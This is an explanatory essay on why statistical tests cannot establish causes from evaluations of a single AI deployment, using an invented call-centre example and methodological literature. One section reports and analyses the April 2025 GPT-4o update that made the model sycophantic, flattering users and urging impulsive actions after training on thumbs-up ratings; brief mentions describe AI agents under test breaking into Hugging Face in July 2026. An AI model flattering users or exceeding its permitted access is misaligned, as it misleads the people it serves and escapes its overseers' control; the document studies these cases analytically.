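# Causal claims from evaluations of a single AI system: why statistical tests fail and what other evidence can show

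## What is a single-case evaluation, and what does a statistical causal test need?

A single-case evaluation studies one AI system, one organisation or one incident to explain what happened there. The main difficulty is that there are many possible causes and few independent measurements for choosing among them. Political scientists had already faced this problem when comparing a handful of countries, as had evaluators of schools and welfare programmes when judging one programme in one place.

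In an invented example, an agency introduces an AI assistant in its only call centre. Complaints average 120 a month in the six months before and 90 in the six months after. The managers ask whether the assistant reduced complaints, but in the month it was introduced, the agency also hired ten staff, simplified a form and changed how it records complaints.

The call centre is the *case*, the one thing the evaluation is about. An *observation* is one recorded value of the outcome, together with the conditions under which it arose. Each month's complaint total is an observation, so this one case has twelve. Gerring (2007) makes the same distinction in *Case Study Research*, defining a case as a bounded phenomenon that a researcher observes once or over a period, and that may yield one observation or many.

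The *unit of analysis* is the kind of thing a claim is about, and an evaluator must count independent instances of it. The managers' claim is about the assistant's effect on a call centre, and they have one call centre. If they had asked only whether the assistant gives callers the right opening hours, the unit would be a reply, and they would have thousands. The unit depends on the claim. Gerring's earlier article, *What Is a Case Study and What Is It Good for?* (2004), gives the example of a country, which can be one unit in a study of nations or a whole population in a study of its citizens.

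Each of the four changes is a *candidate cause*, a condition that may have produced the outcome. The new recording rule could lower the number of recorded complaints without any caller getting better service. The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if one candidate cause had been absent and everything else had been the same. For the assistant, it is the number of complaints the centre would have received in the later six months with the extra staff, the simpler form and the new recording rule, but without the assistant. Nobody knows that number, and the earlier average of 120 is a poor substitute because it describes a centre with none of the four changes. Subtracting 120 from 90 therefore gives the combined effect of everything that changed between the two periods, including the season.

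AI evaluators face the same situation when they study a system in use, a whole organisation or an incident. For example, University of Michigan researchers checked the records company Epic's sepsis-warning model in their own hospital, and an ethics audit examined the drug company AstraZeneca. An example of an incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing.

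### What a statistical causal test needs

*Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) defines an effect as the difference between what did happen and what would have happened without the treatment. Nobody can observe the same people with and without a treatment at once, so researchers need a reasonable stand-in for what would have happened without it. The book's example is a diet that prevents brain damage in infants with an inherited metabolic disorder. A researcher could compare infants on the diet with similar infants who are not on it, but those are different infants. The researcher could also compare the same infants before and after the diet starts, but by then they are older and some damage may be permanent. The managers of the call centre could likewise compare it with someone else's call centre now or with their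 own last year, and both comparisons are imperfect.

The textbook takes its conditions for calling a relationship causal from John Stuart Mill. The cause must come before the effect, the two must be related, and no other plausible explanation can account for the effect. In the call centre, the assistant came before the fall in complaints and was related to it, but three other explanations remain plausible.

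These conditions determine what data a statistical test of a causal claim needs. The supposed cause has to vary. Gerring argues that all empirical evidence of a causal relationship consists of two things changing together, and that one unit observed at one moment, with no variation inside it, gives no evidence, just as a single point does not determine a line. A before-and-after study does only slightly better, with two observations of the unit.

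The test also needs a comparison that stands in for the counterfactual, so that the two conditions differ in the supposed cause and in nothing else that affects the outcome. It needs replication too, because complaints rise and fall for unrecorded reasons. Whether 30 fewer a month is a large drop or a trivial one depends on how much the total varies when nothing of interest has changed. We can estimate that variation from several independent instances under the same condition, but not from one.

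A randomised trial meets all of these demands. If the agency ran forty call centres instead of one, it could draw lots to decide which twenty would get the assistant. The lottery would create both the variation and the comparison. If every centre simplified the form in the same month, the effect would be present in both groups and cancel out when they were compared. If only some centres hired staff, the lottery would tend to spread those centres over both groups. Lijphart (1971), in *Comparative Politics and the Comparative Method*, describes the logic in much the same way and cautions that randomisation makes the groups alike with very high probability but not with certainty.

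The remaining imbalance is a matter of chance, and the replication lets the evaluator measure it. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the change in monthly complaints among centres in the same group, that is, the typical distance of a centre from its group's average. The standard error of the difference between the two groups, its typical error through chance, is then

s × √(1/20 + 1/20).

With s = 15, the standard error is about 4.7 complaints, so a difference of 30 between the groups would be more than six standard errors, far more than chance would plausibly produce. With s = 60, the standard error is 19, so the same difference is about one and a half standard errors, and chance could easily explain it. The estimate of s has 38 *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent observations left after estimating two group averages from the forty centres. With only one centre in each group,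 each centre's count is its group's average, which leaves no degrees of freedom for estimating s. Without s, the formula cannot give a standard error.

Even when a trial assigns people to groups at random correctly, problems in practice can also spoil the comparison, and AI adds some of its own. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that adapts the standards of medicine, economics and psychology to trials of AI use, lists several: people in the group without AI may use a chatbot anyway, colleagues in different groups may share what they have learned, and the supplier may update the model halfway through.

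### Four kinds of validity

Shadish, Cook and Campbell separate four questions about a causal study, and a study can do well on one while doing badly on another.

- Statistical conclusion validity: do the data and the analysis justify the claim that two variables vary together, and by how much? For the call centre, did complaints really fall, or is 90 against 120 ordinary fluctuation?
- Internal validity: is the association due to the supposed cause? Did the assistant bring complaints down, or did the staff, the form or the recording rule?
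- Construct validity: do the measures and treatments stand for the things the claim names? Does a recorded complaint still mean a dissatisfied caller after the recording rule changed?
- External validity: does the causal relationship hold for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes? Would another agency see the same fall?

Statistical conclusion validity and internal validity are the easiest to confuse, because both bear on whether "the result is real". Suppose the call centre's monthly totals scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference between the two six-month averages is then 10 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 5.8, and the fall of 30 is about five times as large. A conventional t-test, which assumes independent months, gives a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if nothing had changed, a gap this wide would turn up less than once in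 a thousand tries. The managers can reasonably conclude that recorded complaints fell, but the test doesn't show why. The same calculation, with the same p-value, also supports the sentence "complaints fell when the ten new staff arrived".

An internally valid experiment can also be too small to reliably detect a real effect. Suppose the agency picks forty of its call handlers and randomly assigns twenty to work with the assistant and twenty to work without it, and suppose that everyone complies and nobody shares tips. The comparison is internally valid. But if the assistant's true effect on a handler's complaint rate is 0.4 standard deviations, a respectable size, a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 will detect it only about a quarter of the time. The study will probably find no significant effect, and the managers would be wrong to take that as proof that the assistant does nothing.

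This weakness is called low *power*, and it is one of the main threats to statistical conclusion validity. Unreliable measurement is another. If two clerks would sort the same angry call differently, their inconsistency adds noise and hides real differences. The agency's new recording rule is a worse problem than noise because it may shift all six later totals in one direction. More months of data would only make the estimate of the shifted total more precise.

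The data can also violate a test's assumptions. The t-test above treats the months as independent, but a billing error in March may still be generating complaints in May. If so, the twelve months carry less information than twelve independent months would. Finally, running many analyses makes a false positive more likely. Twenty independent comparisons of quantities that do not differ have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. An agency that looks at complaints by weekday, by topic and by region, and then reports the weekday that improved, runs this risk even if no one meant to mislead.

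To address these threats, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter threshold of p < 0.005 for novel causal claims about AI, a tenth of the usual 0.05. This follows a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues to redefine statistical significance. The reasons are that early studies in a young field set precedents, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and decisions about deployment may depend on the results. The lower threshold reduces the chance of at least one false alarm in those twenty comparisons from 64 to about 10 per cent.

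Direct replications may use a looser threshold, as may preregistered trials with more than a thousand participants in each group. Researchers should report the exact p-value with an effect size and a confidence interval, and describe the evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of sorting results into significant and not significant.

Such trials need large samples. When there are no earlier results, the guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.4, a trial needs roughly 100 people in each group at the 0.05 threshold and about 170 at 0.005. For an effect of 0.3, the figures are about 175 and 300. A trial that tests whether the effect differs between, say, novices and experts needs a sample about four times as large, by the guidelines' rule of thumb.

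These rules are demanding, and nobody has yet shown that following them makes studies better. The paper states that its framework has not been piloted or systematically reviewed by the community. The framework also covers only experiments that randomise people's access to AI, and leaves out the observational studies that a single organisation can more often afford. If the call centre's monthly totals had scattered by 20 instead of 10, the p-value for the fall would be about 0.03, which meets the old threshold but not the new one. But no threshold, however strict, would help answer the managers' question. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains under internal validity that an organisation that adopts AI may improve because of other changes it made in the same period.

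The paper's template for a well-scoped finding includes the population, the AI condition to which people were assigned, the size of the change, the counterfactual and the period. The managers can fill in the period and the size of the recorded change, but they have no assignment to report and only last year to use as the counterfactual.

Causal knowledge of single events is still possible. The psychologist Lee Cronbach objected to internal validity partly because he thought one experiment cannot establish a cause. Shadish and colleagues reply that criminal courts decide whether a defendant caused a death, even though the defendant may never have stood trial before and nobody can rerun the event. The court asks whether the act came first, whether it was connected with the death, whether other causes are implausible and whether the victim would otherwise have lived. These are the questions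 of causal inference, and a court can answer them without a standard error. Shadish and colleagues are much less hopeful about case studies in evaluation, because they think qualitative methods usually leave unclear how the people who received a treatment would have changed without it.

### More variables than data points

Methodologists often summarise the trouble with single cases as "more variables than data points". The phrase condenses a definition by Robert Yin, author of a widely used textbook on case studies. *The case study approach*, an article on the method for medical researchers, reproduces Yin's wording from 1994 and 1999, which describes case studies as research situations in which "the number of variables of interest far outstrips the number of datapoints". Yin uses this to describe case studies without criticising them. His 2009 definition, in the same article, adds that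 the boundary between the subject and its context is often unclear. This fits AI in the workplace fairly well. For example, whether the simplified form is part of "the assistant" or its context depends on whether the agency simplified it so that the assistant could read it.

The statistical worry goes back further, to Lijphart's 1971 article about political scientists who compare countries. He summarized their main problems as "many variables, small number of cases", though later writers mostly quote his shorter version, "many variables, small N". He thought that nearly all social science involved many variables, but that the shortage of cases was specific to small-scale comparison. This shortage made the variables harder to manage, because a researcher who wants to hold several of them constant must divide the cases into ever smaller groups and soon runs out of cases.

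Lijphart's formula counts cases, while Yin's counts data points, which are closer to observations. A single call centre with twelve monthly totals provides one case and twelve data points, and it would provide 365 data points a year if the agency published daily figures. Lijphart's count is more informative for the managers' question because every daily figure would come from the same centre, with all four changes either absent or present together.

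Lijphart's proposed remedies were to add cases, merge variables that measure much the same thing, choose cases that are alike in most respects, and concentrate on the variables that matter most. Merging would not help the call centre, because combining the assistant and the new staff into a single variable called "modernisation" would make it impossible to separate the assistant's effect. Comparison with a similar centre that made the other changes without the assistant would help a good deal, if such a centre exists. Lijphart also considered following one country through time, which he thought generally controls for other variables better than comparing two different countries. But he cautioned that "the same country is not really the same at different times", and the same is true of the call centre in the managers' before-and-after figures.

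## Why can one change in outcome not be divided among several candidate causes?

The managers of the invented call centre have one number to explain, a fall of 30 complaints a month, and four changes that could explain it. If the effects of the four changes simply add up, and nothing else affected complaints, then

assistant + staff + form + recording = −30,

where each word stands for that change's effect on monthly complaints. This is one equation with four unknowns. The managers can pick any values they like for three of the effects, and there will always be a fourth value that makes the total come out right. Here are three of the infinitely many solutions:

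| Story | Assistant | New staff | Simpler form | Recording rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant did everything | −30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| The assistant did nothing | 0 | −10 | −15 | −5 | −30 |
| The assistant raised complaints | +10 | −20 | −10 | −10 | −30 |

All three explanations fit the data exactly, but they lead to opposite decisions. If the assistant caused the entire drop in complaints, the agency should keep it. If the assistant increased complaints, the agency should switch it off, because the other changes are hiding the increase.

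*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994), a textbook on qualitative research in political science, gives an example with two causes. A single observation has an outcome of 35, and the two explanatory variables have the values 3 and 5, so the effects per unit must satisfy 35 = 3b₁ + 5b₂. The pairs (10, 1), (5, 4) and (−10, 13) all satisfy this equation. The example assumes, unrealistically, that chance played no part in the outcome, so the difficulty does not come from noise, and the call centre would face it even if it counted its complaints perfectly.

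Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the managers were sure that none of the changes could raise complaints, the last explanation would be ruled out and each effect would have to lie between −30 and 0. But the assistant could still have caused all of the drop in complaints or none of it.

### Why twelve months do not help

The managers might object that they have twelve monthly totals, which ought to be enough for four effects. To use them, an analyst would set up a regression, a model that predicts the outcome as a baseline plus an effect for each explanatory variable. Each change gets a column of data with a 0 for every month without it and a 1 for every month with it. Because all four changes began in the same month, all four columns contain six zeros followed by six ones. They are the same column under four names, and the model reduces to

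complaints = baseline + (assistant + staff + form + recording) × after + noise,

where "after" is 0 in the first six months and 1 in the last six. The regression can estimate the baseline, 120, and the sum in the brackets, −30. If monthly totals scatter with a standard deviation of 10, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the sum runs from about −43 to −17. Daily figures would narrow that interval but could not split the sum.

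Statisticians call this problem perfect *collinearity*, which means that one explanatory variable can be predicted exactly from the others. King and colleagues illustrate it with a survey in which every woman happens to be pregnant. The columns for sex and pregnancy in that dataset are identical, so no method of estimation can separate their effects.

Software can hide the problem. When several columns are identical, the statistics language R estimates an effect only for the first, leaves the others blank and prints a short note. The whole −30 therefore appears as the effect of whichever change the analyst listed first.

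Columns that are nearly identical cause a milder form of the same problem. Suppose the ten staff had arrived one month after the other changes. The seventh month would then be the only one with the other changes but without the new staff, so the estimate of the staff's effect would depend on how that month compared with the five after it. The estimate would have a standard error of about 11 complaints, so the managers could easily miss a real effect of 10 or 15.

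### Degrees of freedom and overfitting

Even when every column is different, an analyst can run out of data. A regression with an intercept (the baseline) and *k* explanatory variables, fitted to *n* observations, has

n − k − 1

degrees of freedom. As in the trial of forty call centres, a standard error needs an estimate of the noise. A regression gets it from the residuals, the gaps between the model's predictions and the data. Pollock, in *Econometrics*, estimates the variance of the noise by adding up the squared residuals and dividing by the degrees of freedom. (His formula looks slightly different because his *k* includes the intercept.)

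At zero degrees of freedom, the model passes through every data point, as a straight line passes through any two points. All the residuals are zero, and the formula for the noise becomes zero divided by zero, so there is no standard error. This would happen to the call centre's twelve totals with any eleven explanatory variables whose columns were sufficiently different, including rainfall, local football results and the price of coffee.

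The fit becomes misleading well before that point. The usual measure of fit is R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model reproduces. Soch (2025), in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*, proves that when the explanatory variables have no relation at all to the outcome, and the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected R-squared is

k/(n − 1).

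With 12 months and 8 irrelevant variables, the expected R-squared is 8/11, or 0.73. A manager told that a model "explains 73 per cent of the variation in complaints" would probably be impressed, though that is the average result for pure noise. About one time in six, noise would produce an R-squared above 0.9. With 1,000 independent observations and the same 8 variables, the expected R-squared would be below 0.01. Models that fit random variation in their data in this way are *overfitted*, and they predict new data badly.

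*ANOVA and model fit* describes a standard safeguard, the F test, which compares the variation the model reproduces, per explanatory variable, with the variation left over, per degree of freedom. In the example with 8 variables, an R-squared of 0.73 gives an F of 1, which is no evidence of a relationship. The model would need an R-squared of about 0.96 to pass the 0.05 threshold. But the test works only if analysts count every variable they tried. An agency that tries fifty variables and reports only the two or three that happened to correlate with complaints makes the same mistake as one that reports only the weekday that improved.

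### Letting a program choose

Several statistical methods are meant to pick out the variables that matter, even when there are more variables than observations. But on the call centre's data, their answer comes from a rule built into each method.

Stepwise selection adds the variable that most improves the fit, then repeats. Here the four candidates tie, so the program takes one of them, typically the first on the list, and stops because the others add nothing. The lasso fits the data while keeping the sum of the effects' sizes, ignoring signs, as small as possible. That sum is 30 if the assistant did everything, 30 if it did nothing and the others split the fall, and 50 if it raised complaints. The lasso would therefore rule out the explanation in which the assistant did harm, but would not distinguish between the other two. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the effects instead,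 which leads to an even split of about −7.5 for each change.

Each rule is an assumption about the world. The lasso suits situations in which only a few causes matter, and ridge regression suits those in which many causes each matter a little. Analysts with plenty of data can check such an assumption by fitting the model to part of the data and predicting the rest. This check can't help the call centre, because every month has either all four changes or none of them. All three stories in the table predict 120 for any month before the changes and 90 for any month after, so holding back some months would not help the analyst choose between them.

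Bayesian analysis makes the assumption explicit as a prior, a statement of how probable each possible effect was before seeing the data, which the analyst then updates using the data. Suppose the prior treats the four effects as independent, each centred on zero with a standard deviation of 20. Even if the managers learned the total of −30 exactly, the estimate for the assistant would move only to −7.5, and its standard deviation would fall only from 20 to about 17. Further months of the same kind could not reduce the remaining uncertainty.

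### Indeterminate designs and imagined cases

King and colleagues call a research design *indeterminate* when it can teach us virtually nothing about the causal hypotheses. They say this happens when there are more inferences to make than observations, or when the explanatory variables are perfectly collinear. The explanatory variables in the call centre's monthly data are perfectly collinear. If we treat the before-and-after change as a single observation, there are also more inferences to make than observations.

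King and colleagues give an example that resembles many evaluations of organisations. A researcher studies three projects in which pairs of countries jointly built a weapons system, and lists seven plausible reasons why such projects succeed. The officials involved confirm in interviews that these are the important reasons. King and colleagues argue that with seven explanatory variables and three observations, no amount of careful description can show which of the seven hypotheses is correct. They add that researchers in this position often look for more possible causes, which makes the problem worse.

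Their main advice is to find more observations. These may be other cases, or parts of the same case at a different level. For example, the researcher could study each major decision within the three weapons projects, provided the theory has implications for those decisions. For the call centre, the useful additions are observations in which the candidate causes do not all change together. If the agency kept recordings of old calls, clerks could apply the new recording rule to the six months before the change. Suppose the earlier average came out at 110 instead of 120. The recording rule would then account for −10, and the other three effects would have to add up to −20. This second equation leaves three effects unknown, but it rules out the explanation in which the assistant caused the whole drop and nothing else had any effect. Whether thousands of callers would count as thousands of observations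 depends on the unit of analysis.

King and colleagues also recommend studying fewer explanatory variables. In *The Methodology of Presidential Research*, King explains that each additional effect a researcher estimates at the same time makes the estimates of all the others less precise. He also shows how slowly single cases accumulate even when there is only one candidate cause. Suppose a scholar uses each president as one observation to test whether presidents with a certain type of personality are more likely to become rigid in office. If every future president served one term, a reliable answer would arrive between the years 2193 and 4378, depending on the size of the effect and the statistical power required.

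But leaving a variable out is safe only if it is unrelated to the cause of interest or has no effect on the outcome. In King's example, a researcher wants to know whether working with outsiders reduces the influence of a White House staff unit. The researcher can ignore how recently the unit was reorganised if that is unrelated to working with outsiders, but not the ability of the unit's head, because presidents may deliberately put their best people in certain units. In the call centre, the other three changes are all perfectly correlated with the assistant. Even if the assistant did nothing, a model that included only the assistant would attribute the whole −30 to it.

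Sometimes there are no more observations to find, a situation the political scientist James Fearon considered in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (1991). A study with more explanatory variables than cases has negative degrees of freedom. With one case and four variables, it has 1 − 4 − 1 = −4. Fearon argued that a researcher who can't run an experiment then has two ways to support a claim that some factor caused an event. The researcher can find real cases that resemble the original but lack the factor, or argue about what would have happened in the original case without it, which in effect adds an imagined case. Many researchers who study single events rely on such imagined cases without saying so, and Fearon wanted them to state the counterfactual and defend it.

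For the managers, this would mean completing a sentence such as "without the assistant, but with the other three changes, we would have had about 105 complaints a month". That implies the assistant reduced complaints by about 15 a month, but this estimate is no more reliable than the reasoning behind the 105. If the right figure was 85, the assistant increased complaints. Fearon also required the imagined change to be compatible with everything else the researcher holds fixed. If the agency simplified the form only so that the assistant could read it, it would be strange to imagine a call centre with the new form and no assistant, and the managers should perhaps imagine the old form as well.

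An imagined case does not restore the missing degrees of freedom, because its outcome is a judgement, not a measurement. It is useful because other people can see the judgement and dispute it. King and colleagues treat nearly all useful evidence as further observations of a theory's implications, but critics object that evidence about the steps between a cause and its effect works differently.

### Causes that work together

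So far, the effects have added up, but often they don't. Suppose the assistant can read complaints only on the simpler form, and that this form makes no difference to human staff. Either change alone would then have no effect, but together they might remove 20 complaints a month, with the staff and the recording rule accounting for the other 10. This is an *interaction*, where the effect of one cause depends on whether another is present.

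If the changes can interact, there are far more unknowns. Four changes, each on or off, give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. To describe all sixteen outcomes, the managers need a baseline, four single effects and eleven interactions. They have seen only two combinations, everything off and everything on, so the fall of 30 is the sum of fifteen unknown quantities.

Interactions also raise a difficulty that more data would not solve. Suppose the managers learned that the assistant and the form remove 20 complaints together and none separately. The number due to the assistant would then depend on the order in which we imagine adding the two changes. It would be all 20 if the assistant came second and none if it came first. We could give each change half the credit, but that would only be a convention. The managers would do better to ask what would happen if they removed the assistant now, because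 that question has a definite answer, which is 20 more complaints a month.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

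OpenAI says that to make such updates, it trains a pre-trained model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. The ratings combine several differently weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Teams often test many small adjustments separately, and the company then combines them into one model and evaluates that model for release.

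OpenAI's April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI judged that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

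Before the release, offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

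The A/B tests were probably sound evidence that users liked the update, but they were a poor guide to sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then counted thumbs-up ratings in the test, so a model that had learned to flatter could do well in both training and testing. The tests also compared the whole update with the old model, so even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only the combined effect of all the changes.

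OpenAI states that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* cites a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone found the favoured version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that report is right, the team recognised the problem before the release, but only in a version that combined all the changes.

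In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. Days later, in a longer account of 2 May, it blamed several changes acting together. The public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

For the three named changes alone, let U, M and D be the effects on sycophancy of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and let b be the old model's level of sycophancy. Let UM be the interaction between feedback and memory (not the product of U and M), with the other interactions written the same way. There are eight combinations of changes, including no change, and eight unknowns: the baseline, three single effects and four interactions.

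| Changes included | Level of sycophancy | In OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| None | b | The earlier model |
| Feedback | b + U | Tested alone |
| Memory | b + M | Tested alone |
| Fresher data | b + D | Tested alone |
| Feedback, memory | b + U + M + UM | Not mentioned |
| Feedback, data | b + U + D + UD | Not mentioned |
| Memory, data | b + M + D + MD | Not mentioned |
| All three | b + U + M + D + UM + UD + MD + UMD | Released, with other changes |

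OpenAI thus describes testing or releasing five of the eight combinations, and mentions no version with exactly two of the changes. It reports no pre-release sycophancy score for any of the five. In the separate tests, each change looked beneficial on other measures, but those results give no values for U, M or D. After the release, the last version turned out to be much more sycophantic than the first, so the sum of the seven effects is large and positive, which gives one rough equation for seven unknowns. If OpenAI had tested those five versions for sycophancy, it would have learned b, U, M, D and the sum of the four interactions, but not which interaction mattered.

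Training all eight versions and testing each for sycophancy would give eight equations for eight unknowns. With one model per version, the fit would be perfect, but OpenAI could not estimate standard errors because no degrees of freedom would remain (8 − 7 − 1 = 0). Training also involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, so two models trained the same way can behave differently. OpenAI would therefore need to train each version more than once. Three runs of each would produce 24 models and leave 16 degrees of freedom for estimating how much the runs vary.

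The results could then distinguish between explanations that the April evidence can't. If the feedback signal alone produced most of the sycophancy, the company's first statement was nearly right. If each change alone had little effect but the combination had a large one, the later account would gain support. The version with memory and fresher data but no feedback signal would be especially useful because it would show whether the sycophancy would have occurred without the thumbs ratings.

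Interactions are harder to measure than single effects. A single effect is the difference between two versions, whereas the three-way interaction UMD combines the results of all eight. With the same number of runs per version, the interaction's standard error is twice as large, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many runs per version.

The words "among others" mean that there were more changes than OpenAI named, so the full experiment would need even more versions. Five changes would need 32 versions and ten would need 1,024, before any repeats. Engineers often reduce the number by testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations and assuming that the complicated interactions are zero. That would be risky here because OpenAI's own explanation is that the changes caused harm in combination. A smaller experiment would start from the full update and remove one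 change at a time. This takes only one new version per change and shows which removals would have prevented the problem. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT without any of these experiments because restoring the old model removed all the changes at once.

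## Do thousands of users or test runs turn one system into a large sample?

Thousands of records can be a large sample for one claim but a single observation for another. Suppose a checker at the invented call centre reads 10,000 randomly chosen replies from the assistant and finds that 300 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2.7 to 3.3 per cent. This is a precise estimate of how often the assistant gives these callers wrong answers. But the managers want to know what introducing the assistant does to a call centre, and the agency introduced it only once, so all 10,000 replies belong to one observation.

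Other claims need other units.

| Claim | Unit to count | How many one case provides |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers 3 per cent of questions wrongly | Replies | Thousands |
| Callers who use the assistant are more satisfied than callers who reach a person | Users | As many as there are different callers |
| Introducing the assistant reduces complaints at call centres | Sites | One |
| Developers at this firm produce more code once they adopt an AI tool | Developers | As many as the firm employs |
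| Ordering staff to use AI raises output at software firms | Firms | One |
| A new training method makes models less sycophantic | Trained models | One per training run |

A common mistake is to use the large sample size from one row to support a claim in another. A supplier might advertise that its assistant reduces complaints, "based on two million conversations", when only three customers have installed it. Two million is the sample size for a claim about conversations, but the claim about complaints has a sample of three customers.

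### Why people at the same site count for less

Callers to one centre share its staff, opening hours and telephone system, so their experiences are more alike than those of callers to different centres. Statisticians call such a group a *cluster*. They measure the resemblance by *r*, the share of the total variance in the outcome that lies between centres rather than between callers to the same centre. It ranges from 0, when it makes no difference which centre people call, to 1, when all callers to a centre have the same outcome.

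Suppose a researcher surveys *m* people at one site to estimate the average over all such sites. If the total variance is 1, the variance of the estimate is

r + (1 − r)/m.

Surveying more people shrinks the second term. It does nothing to the first, because everyone in the survey still comes from the same site. If the m people had come from m different sites, the variance would have been 1/m. The ratio of the two variances is the *design effect*,

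1 + (m − 1)r,

and dividing the number of people by it gives the number of independent people who would carry the same information.

With 2,000 people at one site and r = 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 1,999 × 0.01, or about 21, so the effective sample size is about 95. As m grows, the effective sample size for one site approaches 1/r, which is 100 here, but never exceeds it. If the same 2,000 people were spread evenly over twenty sites, the effective sample size would be about 1,005. Over two hundred sites, it would be about 1,835.

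Ignoring even an r of 0.01 can invalidate a test. Suppose one centre uses an assistant and another does not, and an analyst compares 2,000 callers from each, treating all 4,000 as independent. The true standard error is about 4.6 times the one the analyst calculates. Even if the assistant has no effect, the analyst will find a significant difference at the 0.05 threshold about two times in three.

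An evaluator who studies a single site cannot calculate r from its data, because r compares sites. They have to take a value from earlier research at several sites, and the result depends heavily on which value they choose. Raising r from 0.01 to 0.05 cuts the largest effective sample one site can provide from 100 people to 20. This limits King, Keohane and Verba's advice to look for more observations inside a case, because surveying more callers at one centre adds very little to a claim about call centres in general.

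Clustering also affects claims about replies. Hermann, Hu and Mozer point out in *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers*, a tutorial at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, that the usual error bar on an average assumes independent samples. Suppose the checker had collected 10,000 replies by asking the assistant 100 questions 100 times each. Some questions are harder than others, so replies to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If 30 per cent of the variance lies between questions, the 10,000 replies give about as much information as 326 independent ones, and repeating the same questions could never raise that figure above 333. Writing more questions would help more. Several AI agents working at the same time may not be independent either, since they can influence one another, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

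### Why one treated site is worse still

The design effect accounts only for ordinary differences between sites. At the *treated* site, the one that introduced the system, anything else that happened at the same time also affected the same people, so surveying more callers cannot separate the assistant's effect from the effects of the other three changes.

A comparison with other sites removes part of this problem. In a *difference-in-differences* study, the evaluator takes the change at the treated site and subtracts the average change over the same period at sites that did not introduce the system. This removes the effects of seasonal patterns, national news and anything else that moved all the sites equally, but not the effects of anything that happened only at the treated site.

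Conley and Taber show in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* that the estimate equals the true effect plus noise, and that part of the noise comes from the treated group. Adding more comparison groups averages out their noise but does not reduce the treated group's. With data from a thousand untreated call centres, the managers could measure very accurately how complaints changed elsewhere, but their estimate would still include the ordinary ups and downs of their own centre.

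Standard software can miss this noise. With one treated unit, a regression fits that unit's outcome perfectly, so its residual is zero and a common standard-error formula treats its noise as zero. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated this with one treated unit, 100 untreated ones and no treatment effect. A test that should have given a false positive 5 per cent of the time gave one 84 per cent of the time, and the rate was still 15 per cent with five treated units. They attribute the problem to the small number of treated units, whatever their share of the total, and advise researchers with a single treated cluster not to report the usual clustered standard errors.

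The missing information about the treated unit's noise has to come from somewhere else, and Alvarez and colleagues group the available methods by its source. Some use the untreated units, which requires assuming that the treated unit is about as noisy as they are. Others use earlier periods of the treated unit, which requires assuming that its noise behaves the same way over time. These methods typically need many earlier periods, but the call centre has only six earlier months.

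Donald and Lang (2007), in *Inference with Difference-in-Differences and Other Panel Data*, found that the usual large-sample approximations are poor when a study has few groups, but that in some cases the test statistic follows a t distribution, which accounts for the small number. Conley and Taber object that the necessary conditions often fail, because the noise in a group may not follow a normal distribution or may carry over from one period to the next.

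Their own method drops both conditions. For each untreated group, the researcher calculates how far its outcome moved relative to the others. These movements show the ordinary noise, and the treated group's change counts as evidence of an effect only if it is unusual compared with them. In their example, on state scholarships for students with good grades, the estimated effect is 0.08 with a 90 per cent confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.19, so the true effect could be zero. The method does need many untreated groups, and it assumes that noise has the same distribution in treated and untreated groups. That would be true if the treatment had been assigned at random, but a call centre that adopts AI early may well be unusual.

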